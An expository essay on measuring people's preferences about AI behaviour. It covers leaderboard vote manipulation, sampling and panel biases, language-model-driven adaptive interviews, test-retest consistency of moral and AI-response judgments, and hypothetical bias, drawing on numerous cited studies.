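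People who vote for a model regardless of its answers can also distort a ranking. Suppose a model has won 55% of 5,000 votes against opponents of average strength. Another 233 votes, all in its favour, would raise its share to 57%, a gain of about 14 Elo points. That is enough to overtake any rival less than 14 points ahead. Raising its share to 70% would take 2,500 such votes, a third of the new total. A small campaign can therefore reorder closely ranked models, but it would take a much larger one to make a mediocre model look outstanding.

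Blind voting makes cheating harder, because a cheater has to recognise the model before voting for it. If the site draws two models at random from 100, a given model appears in only one comparison in 50, so those 233 votes would take about 11,650 comparisons. Few people would do that by hand, but software can. A distinctive writing style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Limits on votes per account and checks for unusual voting patterns make cheating harder still.

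Organised votes from real people are harder to deal with. Fans of GPT-4o who vote for anything that sounds like it may sincerely prefer it, and a site that removed their votes would be discarding real preferences. Publishing margins of error and grouping models whose scores are too close to separate would at least make small campaigns less rewarding. But margins of error don't measure bias, and they shrink as votes accumulate even if many of the votes are fake.

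### Random samples and paid panels

The traditional way to avoid self-selection is a probability sample. The researcher draws people at random from a list that covers the population, such as a register of addresses, so each person has a known chance of being invited. Nobody can volunteer, so a fan club can't join in large numbers.

But many of the people invited will decline. If people who want warnings are more likely to answer, the survey will overstate support for warnings, just as the GPT-5 results that players posted may have overstated support for that model. Unlike with a public website, though, the researcher knows who didn't answer and can follow up with some of them to find out how they differ.

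Probability samples are also slow and expensive. Awad and colleagues argue that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and that testing nine features at once in each would be close to impossible. A public game can cover many more combinations of features.

A company that runs a paid online panel recruits people who take surveys for money or points, then fills quotas so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and gender. When someone drops out, the company can invite a similar person, which makes a high dropout rate easy to miss in the final sample.

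Payment also gives people a reason to finish as many surveys as possible, and a language model can now write the answers for them. Aubert and colleagues looked for people who rushed or kept giving the same rating. Checks like these catch careless humans, but a program can pass them by answering at a normal pace and varying its ratings.

Even a small share of automated answers can badly distort estimates of unusual views. Suppose 2% of people want assistants to refuse all medical questions, and 10% of responses come from programs that answer yes or no at random. The survey's estimate would be 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. If the programs get their answers from a chatbot instead, a study of how people want chatbots to behave will partly record the chatbot's answers. Unpaid games remove the financial motive for automating responses, unless players can exchange their points for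 something valuable.

Researchers can combine these approaches to separate the effects of play from the effects of volunteering. They could draw a random sample, give half the game and the other half the same questions without game elements, and also open the game to the public. Differences between the two halves would come from the game, provided that about the same number of people finished in each. Differences between players from the random sample and players from the public would show how much volunteering affects the answers.

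## What do adaptive interviews add to choices and questionnaires?

Games and questionnaires usually collect answers only to questions the researcher thought of beforehand. In an adaptive interview, a language model writes each question after reading the previous answers. It might start by asking what an assistant should do when someone wants help with a legal but dangerous plan, such as the five-day fast. If the person says the assistant should warn the user and then help, the model could ask whether that still holds when the user seems to be a teenager. After a few questions, a model predicts from the transcript what the person would decide in new cases, and the researcher compares the predictions with the person's real decisions.

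### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They tested it on 388 people in three domains:

- content recommendation: which of 16 online articles the person would like to read
- moral reasoning: in which of 28 situations it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread
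- email validation: which of 54 strings look like a well-formed email address

The third domain concerns what people believe about a format rather than what they prefer.

Each person had five minutes to convey their views by one method. Some wrote a description, which was used as a prompt for the model. Others responded to GPT-4, which invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions, depending on the group. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples, chosen at random for one group and to cover varied topics for the other. Between 19 and 31 people used each method in each domain.

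GPT-4 then estimated the probability that the person would say "yes" to each test case. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said "yes" and 0.2 when they said "no". Li and colleagues measured how much higher this score was than GPT-4's score when it knew nothing about the person. They added up the improvement over the five minutes, so methods that learned quickly scored higher.

By this measure, open questions beat both written descriptions and labelled examples for articles, and did about as well as written descriptions on stealing bread. They also beat written descriptions for email addresses, but those descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant, for example, wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Only the invented examples, not the open questions, reliably improved on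 GPT-4's initial guesses about email addresses.

The interviews' advantage came partly from speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions after five minutes, the interviews still tended to do better, but the differences were not always statistically significant. Newer models don't necessarily interpret the transcripts better. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on email addresses because it interpreted careless answers too literally.

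The interviews helped with gaps that people didn't notice when writing descriptions of their preferences. People who described their taste in articles rated their coverage of it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For descriptions of their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An interviewer can raise cases that a person would have left out, and participants found answering its questions no more demanding than writing a description.

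### Calculating the next question

GPT-4 chose its questions in that study without calculating what information it still lacked. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) adds that calculation with OPEN, a system that combines a language model with the kind of adaptive selection used for forced choices.

GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. Each option combines two of these features, which gives 990 possible pairs of options. A statistical model of how much each feature matters to the person then selects one pair, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with example articles.

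About 40 people took part in each condition and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than pairs that GPT-4 chose by itself. The statistical model also made better predictions than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of pair. People's free answers evidently contained useful information that OPEN could not use, because it accepts only choices between listed features.

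Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Handa and colleagues conclude that people's rankings are a poor guide to their preferences. However, OPEN's own estimates also became less accurate when the researchers reduced them to a ranking, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next. This loss of information may also partly explain why the ranking rule failed in the study of email assistance.

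### Asking a little and inferring the rest

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on inference. Its system, Pep, asks five questions and fills in the remaining preferences from patterns in other users' profiles. For instance, if a user rejects a conversational tone, Pep infers that they probably want formal definitions. Each test task had 20 to 30 possible preferences, and a typical user cared about two to four of them.

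They scored the resulting responses on a scale where 0 meant knowing nothing about the user and 100 meant knowing their full profile. Pep averaged 80.8 across four subjects, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. But a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5. Most of Pep's score therefore came from knowing the population, and its five questions added only about five points. The trained interviewer did worse than asking nothing in three of the four subjects. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved Pep about one question.

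Average scores can hide who benefits from a question. Park, Donahue and Raghavan analyse this with a simple mathematical model in *When to Ask a Question*. Suppose each user has ten preferences, each for either option A or option B. Four in five users prefer A nine times in ten, and the rest prefer B nine times in ten.

A system that asks nothing and always guesses A will get one of ten preferences wrong for a typical majority user and nine wrong for a typical minority user. If it asks about one preference and fills in the other nine to match, it will get about 1.6 wrong for either user. But if answering a question is as annoying as one wrong guess, asking doesn't make the average user better off. A developer who looks only at the average might therefore not bother to ask, which would leave minority users with mostly wrong guesses. In a higher-stakes example from Bose and colleagues, a runner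 with a headache may want ibuprofen, but a pregnant woman should avoid it and may not know that she needs to mention her pregnancy.

*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) found that when models used interviews to predict people's survey answers, the predictions varied less than the real answers, and their accuracy differed from person to person.

### What do people mean by "truthful"?

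Filling in preferences from other people's profiles also assumes that people mean the same thing by the same words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, give good reason to doubt this. They analysed instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote in their own words for how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. These answers separate priorities more clearly than PRISM's rating scales, but someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted.

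Many participants who asked for truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who elaborated, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to follow expert consensus or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. Two people could both rate truthfulness 100 out of 100 and still disagree about whether an answer on a disputed subject was truthful.

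Participants disagreed openly on other subjects. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often because they saw them as censorship. Participants also attached conditions to their preferences, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A forced choice will miss such a condition unless the researcher happened to vary it.

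The exact percentages are uncertain because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. PRISM asked the question without a follow-up. An interviewer could have used one more turn to ask the people who wrote "be accurate" what they would count as accurate.

### Following up on a conflict

An interviewer can also ask about a mismatch between what people choose and the reasons they give. Liscio and colleagues developed a way to detect these mismatches in their Dutch energy survey. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to having the municipality take the lead, an option that other residents had supported for reasons including cost, cooperation and leadership. If this resident's written explanation mentions only leadership, the method stops counting the 60 points as support for any value that had ranked above leadership, and recalculates the ranking.

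Two evaluators read some residents' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. They agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made. On those comparisons, rankings that combined choices with explanations matched the evaluators' judgments 2.64 times as often as rankings from choices alone. Rankings from explanations alone did almost as well. This shows that explanations help software reach the same interpretation as a human reader, but not that the residents would have accepted that interpretation.

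Liscio and colleagues propose following up by asking residents whether the software has understood their explanations. The survey was already over, so they simulated the replies with labels that annotators had given earlier. Starting with the residents whose choices and explanations conflicted most worked no better than picking residents at random. Prioritising conflict tended to select people who had written little, because a short explanation leaves most values tied and so looks very different from a full set of choices.

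### Reflection or persuasion?

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduces Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, an interview system that prompts people to reconsider their answers. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farmer move around a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. GPT-4 Turbo then listed what each person seemed to care about, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it stole apples. People could revise their explanations, and the system finished by asking about a case where their answer was hard to predict. In the second study, nine people discussed Moral Machine dilemmas in the same way.

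Everyone then labelled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the predictions and the other 30 to train a small neural network for each person as a comparison. In both studies, guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| | Respectful farmer | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy from the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy from the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
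| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Estimated time to label 30 cases | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

The last row assumes that 30 labels took three-fifths as long as 50. For the car dilemmas, plain labelling was faster and much more accurate than the dialogue, though it had an advantage because the test used the same kind of answer.

The dialogue did better with the farmer, probably because people had very different ideas of respect. Participants used 12 considerations between them, and only two used the same set. A neural network trained on everybody's labels reached 77% on the dilemmas but did no better than chance with the farmer. There were too few participants to be sure, but a conversation seems most worthwhile when people mean different things by the same word.

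Blair and colleagues attribute the improvement over first explanations to reflection, but it could also have come from the extra information the full dialogue gave the model, or from testing after the dialogue. Several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. A model that knew the new definition would predict their later labels better, even if they would never have reached it by themselves. Having participants label some cases before the dialogue would have shown how much their views changed, but not whether they had learned something about their own values or just adopted a suggestion.

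### Does the interviewer change the answer?

Li and colleagues checked for this kind of influence by comparing people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written a description. The two groups said "yes" to the test questions about equally often, which suggests that the interviews did not cause large shifts in one direction. But only 30 people wrote about stealing bread and 91 answered questions about it, so a gap of 20 percentage points on any one question could be due to chance. The totals would also hardly change if the interviews pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

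Poor questions can also waste an interview without changing anyone's mind. Li and colleagues tried another model, Mixtral, with a participant who said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and its questions were about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral's next question was whether they had read about the role of running in building resilience, perhaps "in a post-apocalyptic scenario". A participant in Handa and colleagues' study similarly complained that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda".

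In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted such habits in 15 spoken interviews that a 2025 OpenAI voice model conducted with students. Only 4.9% of the model's turns asked for an example or more detail. Of the turns with a question, 28.7% had several, although the model was instructed to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. The model also tended to praise or judge answers instead of just acknowledging them. Praise may encourage people to say more, but it can also teach them which opinions get praised. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the praise had either effect, and newer models may behave differently.

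Human interviewers influence people too. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites years of research suggesting that people are more open about sensitive subjects when no human is asking. It also warns that people answering by voice may round numbers more and favour the first or last option they hear. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to a text interview with a trained human or an AI. The AI collected more text overall because it wrote its questions faster. The answers given to humans were slightly more specific, scoring 3.8 against 3.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

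That experiment compared how much people said and how specific they were, not whether the interviewer had changed their views. None of these studies randomly varied how leading the questions were. Researchers could do so by asking half of the participants "What should the assistant do?" and the other half "Should the assistant warn the user first?", then giving everyone the same choices between responses. If the second group chose responses with warnings more often, the question would have created some of that preference.

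### Models as respondents and judges

An interviewer's mistakes are harder to detect when a model also plays the respondent or scores the result. Li, Handa and Blair all tested predictions against real people's decisions, so misunderstanding someone would make the predictions less accurate. Bose and colleagues tested Pep on simulated users, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the final responses and judged how well they fitted each user's profile. Earlier human checks of the benchmark support this scoring. But the simulated users' preferences all came from the same list of criteria that Pep used to choose its questions, so the test couldn't show whether Pep would miss preferences outside that list.

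Li and colleagues found that the methods that worked best on simulated participants generally also worked best on real ones in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the task about stealing bread. A developer who wants to interview people about contested AI behaviour therefore shouldn't choose a method by testing it on simulated users.

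## Would the same person give the same answer again?

A simple test of any of these methods is to ask the same person the same question twice. If someone picks the warning-first fasting plan on Monday and the refusal on Thursday, a developer who saw only Monday's answer would be wrong about Thursday's. Most studies of what people want from AI ask each question once, so they can't detect such changes. The best evidence on whether people repeat their answers comes from two projects on another moral choice, which of two patients should get a kidney.

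### Repeats that people don't notice

Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose between invented patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The larger of their two studies showed those six pairs twice per session. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the researchers shuffled which patient was on the left and the order of features such as years on the waiting list.

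Among the 52 people analysed in the larger study, average response stability was at least 99% for three easy pairs and 86 to 88% for three pairs on which participants disagreed with one another. On the latter pairs, people therefore departed from their own usual choice in 12 to 14% of showings. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the rate was 10% for the one comparably controversial pair. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered all six pairs the same way every time. Misplaced clicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

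*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with more people and fewer sessions. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and also saw six repeated pairs twice in each. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient.

Both sets of figures probably make people look more consistent than they are. Response stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who clicks at random will usually pick one patient more often by luck. That person's average stability would be 59% over 20 showings and 66% over six, so having fewer repeats inflates the figure more. Dropout may also have raised the figures. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and those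 who kept coming back may have been more careful than the rest.

### How often is one answer wrong?

Suppose that two showings of the same pair get different answers 15% of the time. If each answer has the same independent chance *e* of misreporting the person's real preference, two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$2e(1 - e) = 0.15$$

This gives an *e* of about 0.08, so a single answer is wrong about 8% of the time. If the researcher asks three times and takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two answers are:

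$$3e^2(1 - e) + e^3 \approx 0.02$$

Two extra questions therefore cut the error from 8% to 2%.

The 15% in this example is how often two answers to the same question differ. People depart from their usual answer less often than that. Someone who does so 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice. If they were asked three times, the majority answer would differ from their usual one about 5% of the time.

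The calculation fails if people's preferences have changed. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 15% of people change their minds between the second and third showings. The second and third answers differ 15% of the time, as before. But for everyone who changed their mind, the majority of the three answers gives their old preference. The majority is therefore wrong about current preferences 15% of the time, while the latest answer alone would always be right.

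Errors can also be correlated. A person who misreads a feature, or is in a bad mood for a whole session, may make the same mistake three times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this problem for groups of annotators, who often work for the same company under similar conditions. If the correlation among the errors of 200 such annotators were just 0.05, averaging their answers would reduce error only as much as averaging answers from about 18 independent annotators.

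### Close calls and slow answers

People change their answers most often when they value the options almost equally. Both kidney projects used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. Part of the link between small gaps and instability could be a statistical artifact, because erratic answers produce small estimated weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found a correlation of 0.54 between the score gap and response stability for the three controversial pairs.

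The amount of information on the screen seems to matter less. One easy pair differed on five features, as all three controversial pairs did, yet people gave their usual answer to it 99% of the time.

Haste is also a poor explanation. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer to a controversial pair. For one pair, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and usual ones took 9.1 seconds. Keswani and colleagues also found that people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers. Discarding the fastest answers would therefore do little to make the data more consistent.

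Response time is a crude measure of thought, though. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of AI responses before choosing one. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. A long response time could reflect either behaviour.

### Did people change how they decide?

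Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To use the other answers too, Keswani and colleagues measured *model stability*, the degree to which statistical models fitted to a person's different sessions make the same predictions. They fitted one model to the 60 answers from each session and had the models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then corrected for agreement by chance:

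$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so two models of the same person will differ even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. In the larger study, models from different sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs for the simulated people and 79.6% for the real ones. Imprecision in the models therefore accounted for more than half of the disagreement for real people.

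Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated people never made mistakes. A real person with fixed priorities who makes mistakes on close calls would also score below 88.6%, so random error may account for a good deal of the gap.

They also found that models of two different people matched on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. This comparison exaggerates how similar people are to strangers, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

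### Are unstable people harder to predict?

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures. Software trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points.

The software may still have learned the right priorities, because erratic choices are hard to predict even from those. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group became more frequent in sessions further from the one used for training. This is a better sign of real change, because noise at a constant level wouldn't cause it, although growing carelessness could.

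People with stable responses were no better at describing their own priorities. After the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The scores of people with stable responses were further from the weights estimated from their choices, apparently because these people reported using many features while their choices depended on few. The evidence for this difference was borderline, and the difference didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. The mismatch could also arise from sincere reports. Someone who uses a feature only to settle near-ties would report using it, but its effect would barely show up in 60 choices per session.

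### Noise, fatigue, shortcuts and second thoughts

People with stable responses relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two interpretations. Participants may have grown tired or bored and stopped weighing every feature, in which case a developer might prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Both explanations fit the same choices, so a researcher needs a study design in which they would lead to different results.

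| Explanation | What the answers should look like | A design that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers scatter around the same usual choice, mostly on close calls | Repeat items within a session and again days later |
| Fatigue | Consistency falls late in a session and recovers after a rest | Place repeats early or late at random, and vary session length |
| Simpler decision rule | One feature gains weight, others lose it, and the change lasts | Give some people short sessions and see if they simplify too |
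| Considered change of mind | The answer switches and then stays switched | Give a random half new information, then retest later |

Repeating questions both within a session and across sessions is especially useful because it helps separate noise from changes in people's usual answers. Suppose people give different answers to 15% of repeats within a session and 15% of repeats a week apart. Noise alone could explain both. If the figure for repeats a week apart is 25% instead, and the noise hasn't changed, then about 14% of people must have switched their usual answer during the week. Both kidney projects collected the data for such a comparison, but Keswani and colleagues reported only a combined figure. However, people are more likely to remember their first answer within a session, especially with chatbot responses, whose wording is easier to recognise than a list of numbers about a patient.

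Someone who switches answers and keeps the new one may not have thought it over. The switch could also come from a shortcut or from practice. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some AI-made images again after six months. The new ratings agreed moderately with the earlier ones, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers looked at the images whose ratings had changed and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. If that is right, averaging the two sets of ratings would mix a novice's judgments with a more experienced person's.

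People's explanations of why they changed their answer may not be trustworthy. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 annotators chose the better of two AI responses and then justified some of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Annotators reported only 9% of these swaps. One annotator picked a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate".

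Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, so some people noticed more than they reported. Paid workers may be reluctant to complain. The page also didn't show the two responses together, so people may have forgotten which text was which. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. But if people can fluently justify a choice they never made, a fluent justification for a new answer is weak evidence of careful thought. Asking for the reason before revealing that the answer has changed would at least prevent people from inventing an explanation for the change.

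### Left, right, first and last

An option's position can produce an apparent preference, as it did with the identical stockings. Recent studies find little sign of this when people compare two AI responses. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same kind of pairs, chose it more than 60% of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* also found no detectable human bias towards either position. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect with four models side by side, where the last position won 28.6% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance.

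An even split between left and right across all participants can hide individual habits, because people who favour the left cancel out people who favour the right. Someone who has no preference between two responses and always clicks on the right-hand one will have a response stability of 100% if the researcher repeats the pair in the same arrangement, but 50% if the researcher swaps the sides half of the time. Shuffling the sides, as both kidney projects did, therefore makes a position habit show up as instability. To distinguish the habit from ordinary wavering, the researcher could repeat some pairs in the same arrangement and others with the sides swapped. A person who changes their answer only after a swap is choosing by position.

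The order of the questions can also affect the answers. A request for a five-day fasting plan may seem mild after a question about explosives and alarming after one about cake. Giving each person a different random order keeps this from biasing the group's average, but it may make individuals look less consistent when a question is repeated after different ones.

### Annotators who judge AI responses twice

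The closest evidence on AI behaviour comes from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). In the original study, 87 people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one with personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases.

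People who first called a response "much better" stuck with it 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". This is consistent with strong preferences being steadier, but with only ten people the difference could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so if anyone did that, full reversals were rarer than 32%.

If we ignore the ties and assume independent errors, 68% agreement means that each answer is wrong about 20% of the time. A majority of three would still be wrong about 10% of the time. Under the same assumptions, software could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. A model that always predicted a person's real preference would match 80% of their single answers, whereas two answers from the same person match only 68% of the time because either can be wrong.

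Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs in which people had called one option "much better" than the other. This makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out close calls, which an assistant will also face.

Higher consistency figures often depend on a lenient standard. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two ratings picked at random from a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The annotators were also rating how similar the responses were, not which was better.

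### Are ratings and direct questions any steadier?

The alternatives to forced choice are unstable too. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM data where one annotator had rated near-identical material twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart out of 100. They also examined ratings of how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person's scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One annotator rated a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

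Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) that asked participants direct moral questions about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. When asked again, between 8 and 20% switched from yes to no or the reverse. Political opinions can be much less stable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a study by Converse (1964) in which many people's answers to the same question months apart were close to random.

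To make the kidney choices comparable, we can use the averages and the spread between people to estimate how often a person shown the same pair twice would give different answers.

| What people answered | How often two answers differed |
|---|---|
| Easy kidney choices, Boerstler and colleagues | About 1% |
| Controversial kidney choices, Boerstler and colleagues | About 20% |
| Which of two AI responses is better, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 32%, counting any moves to "about the same" |
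| Ratings of near-identical AI replies, Ghafouri and colleagues | 20% by at least 15 points |
| Direct questions about sacrificing some to save others | 8–20% |

Forced choice has no obvious advantage here. Difficulty matters much more than format, since the first two rows come from the same people doing the same task. The rating figure also depends on the cut-off. Someone who lowers a reply's rating from 80 to 60 may still prefer it to every alternative.

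General statements about what an AI should do may last longer than judgments of particular cases. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that a statement they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. But approving an old statement is much easier than producing the same one again, and people may be reluctant to reject what they wrote.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two formats more directly, using expert judgments of aesthetic quality. The experts' rankings were more alike when they chose between two items than when they scored each one. Some experts gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items, and others to 81%. These differences make experts disagree with one another, but each expert may still score consistently, so the result doesn't show which format gets the same answer from the same person more often. An experiment could test this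 by giving the same people the same items more than once in each format.

### Steady averages and steady mistakes

A poll can give the same result twice even if most people have changed their answer. Suppose 62 out of 100 people choose the warning-first plan on Monday, and 62 of the same 100 people choose it on Friday. They may be the same 62. But all 38 people who rejected the plan on Monday could now choose it, while 38 of its earlier supporters now reject it, which would mean 76 people had changed their answer.

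People can be evenly split without being undecided. Participants' answers to one of the controversial kidney pairs split 53 to 47, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the division was between people with fairly steady opinions.

Averaging doesn't completely cancel out individual noise. Like random exploration in a game, the noise pulls results towards an even split, though an 8% error rate would only reduce support for the warning from 62% to 60%.

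A developer choosing one default for everyone can tolerate inconsistent answers from individuals, because averaging across people cancels out errors that aren't biased in one direction. This doesn't work for an assistant that adapts to each user, since other people's answers can't cancel out that user's errors.

Consistent answers can come from a habit that has little to do with the question, so removing inconsistent people may not improve the data. Someone who always picks the longer response to get through the task will look perfectly reliable. In the kidney data, people with stable responses tended to use fewer features, so keeping only them would give too much influence to people with simple rules, some of which may be sincere and others shortcuts.

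Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistent annotators make the combined ratings too permissive. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates every request at 100 cannot contradict themselves.

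## Do choices in a game predict behaviour outside it?

A person can give the same answer ten times in a game and still act differently when the choice has consequences. Someone who always picks the fasting plan that opens with a warning over the refusal has shown which text they prefer. Developers usually want to conclude more than that, and the choice could be evidence for at least four different things.

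| What the choice might predict | In the fasting example | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The person keeps bringing such requests to the assistant | Records of later use |
| Purchase | They pay for an assistant that answers this way | Real payments |
| Acceptance | They put up with this behaviour as the rule for everyone | Complaints, cancellations, support for the rule |
| Considered approval | They still think the response was right after living with the result | Asking again later |

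People can disapprove of an assistant but use it because their employer supplies it, or approve of warnings but never pay for them. Evidence about one of these targets is therefore only weak evidence about the other three.

### Hypothetical bias

Catalog of Bias, an online reference, defines hypothetical bias as the reporting of unrealistic behaviour or values in a study, so that what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Economists worry about it because they often use choices between imaginary products to forecast demand for real ones.

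Health economists have compared such forecasts with real decisions. In a 2018 pooled analysis of six studies, choice experiments correctly predicted 88% of decisions to accept what was offered but only 34% of decisions to decline it. If 50 people in 100 took up a new service, an experiment with those success rates would correctly identify 44 of them but would also expect 33 of the other 50 to take it up, so it would forecast 77 users instead of 50. The economists called the predictions reasonable, which seems generous, since the experiment would predict 61 of the 100 decisions correctly and a coin flip would get about 50 right.

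Preferences inferred from people's choices are not necessarily closer to their behaviour than preferences they state directly. In marketing research that pooled comparisons of hypothetical and real prices, indirect methods, which infer what people would pay, overstated the real figure by more than direct questions did.

Exaggeration doesn't change a ranking if it affects every option equally. If people overstate what they would pay for each of two assistants by a fifth, the one they value more still ranks higher. But if one assistant gives warnings, people may exaggerate more for that one, because wanting warnings sounds responsible, and this could change the order.

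A comparison of two chatbot responses is only partly hypothetical, because the person reads the real text and can judge its tone and clarity. But they don't experience the consequences of relying on it, or a month of being addressed in the same tone.

### Approving of a car and buying it

The best-known conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy concerns self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who also worked on the Moral Machine, reported six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

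Other respondents rated how likely they would be to buy such a car, from 0 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers.

These answers are consistent. Everyone is safer on the street if other people's cars minimise deaths, and each buyer is safer still if their own car protects them even when more people die as a result. Asking only about morality, or only about buying, would not have shown this.

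Respondents were less likely to buy a self-driving car when they imagined that the government required such cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying one was 21 with the requirement and 59 without it. Bonnefon and his co-authors warned that such a law could cost lives by delaying a safer technology. In an invented example, 100 people would die each year if everyone drove themselves, 20 if everyone used cars that protect their passengers, and 18 if everyone used cars that minimise deaths. If 60% of drivers switched to the protective cars, 52 people would die, compared with about 84 if only 20% switched to the cars that minimise deaths.

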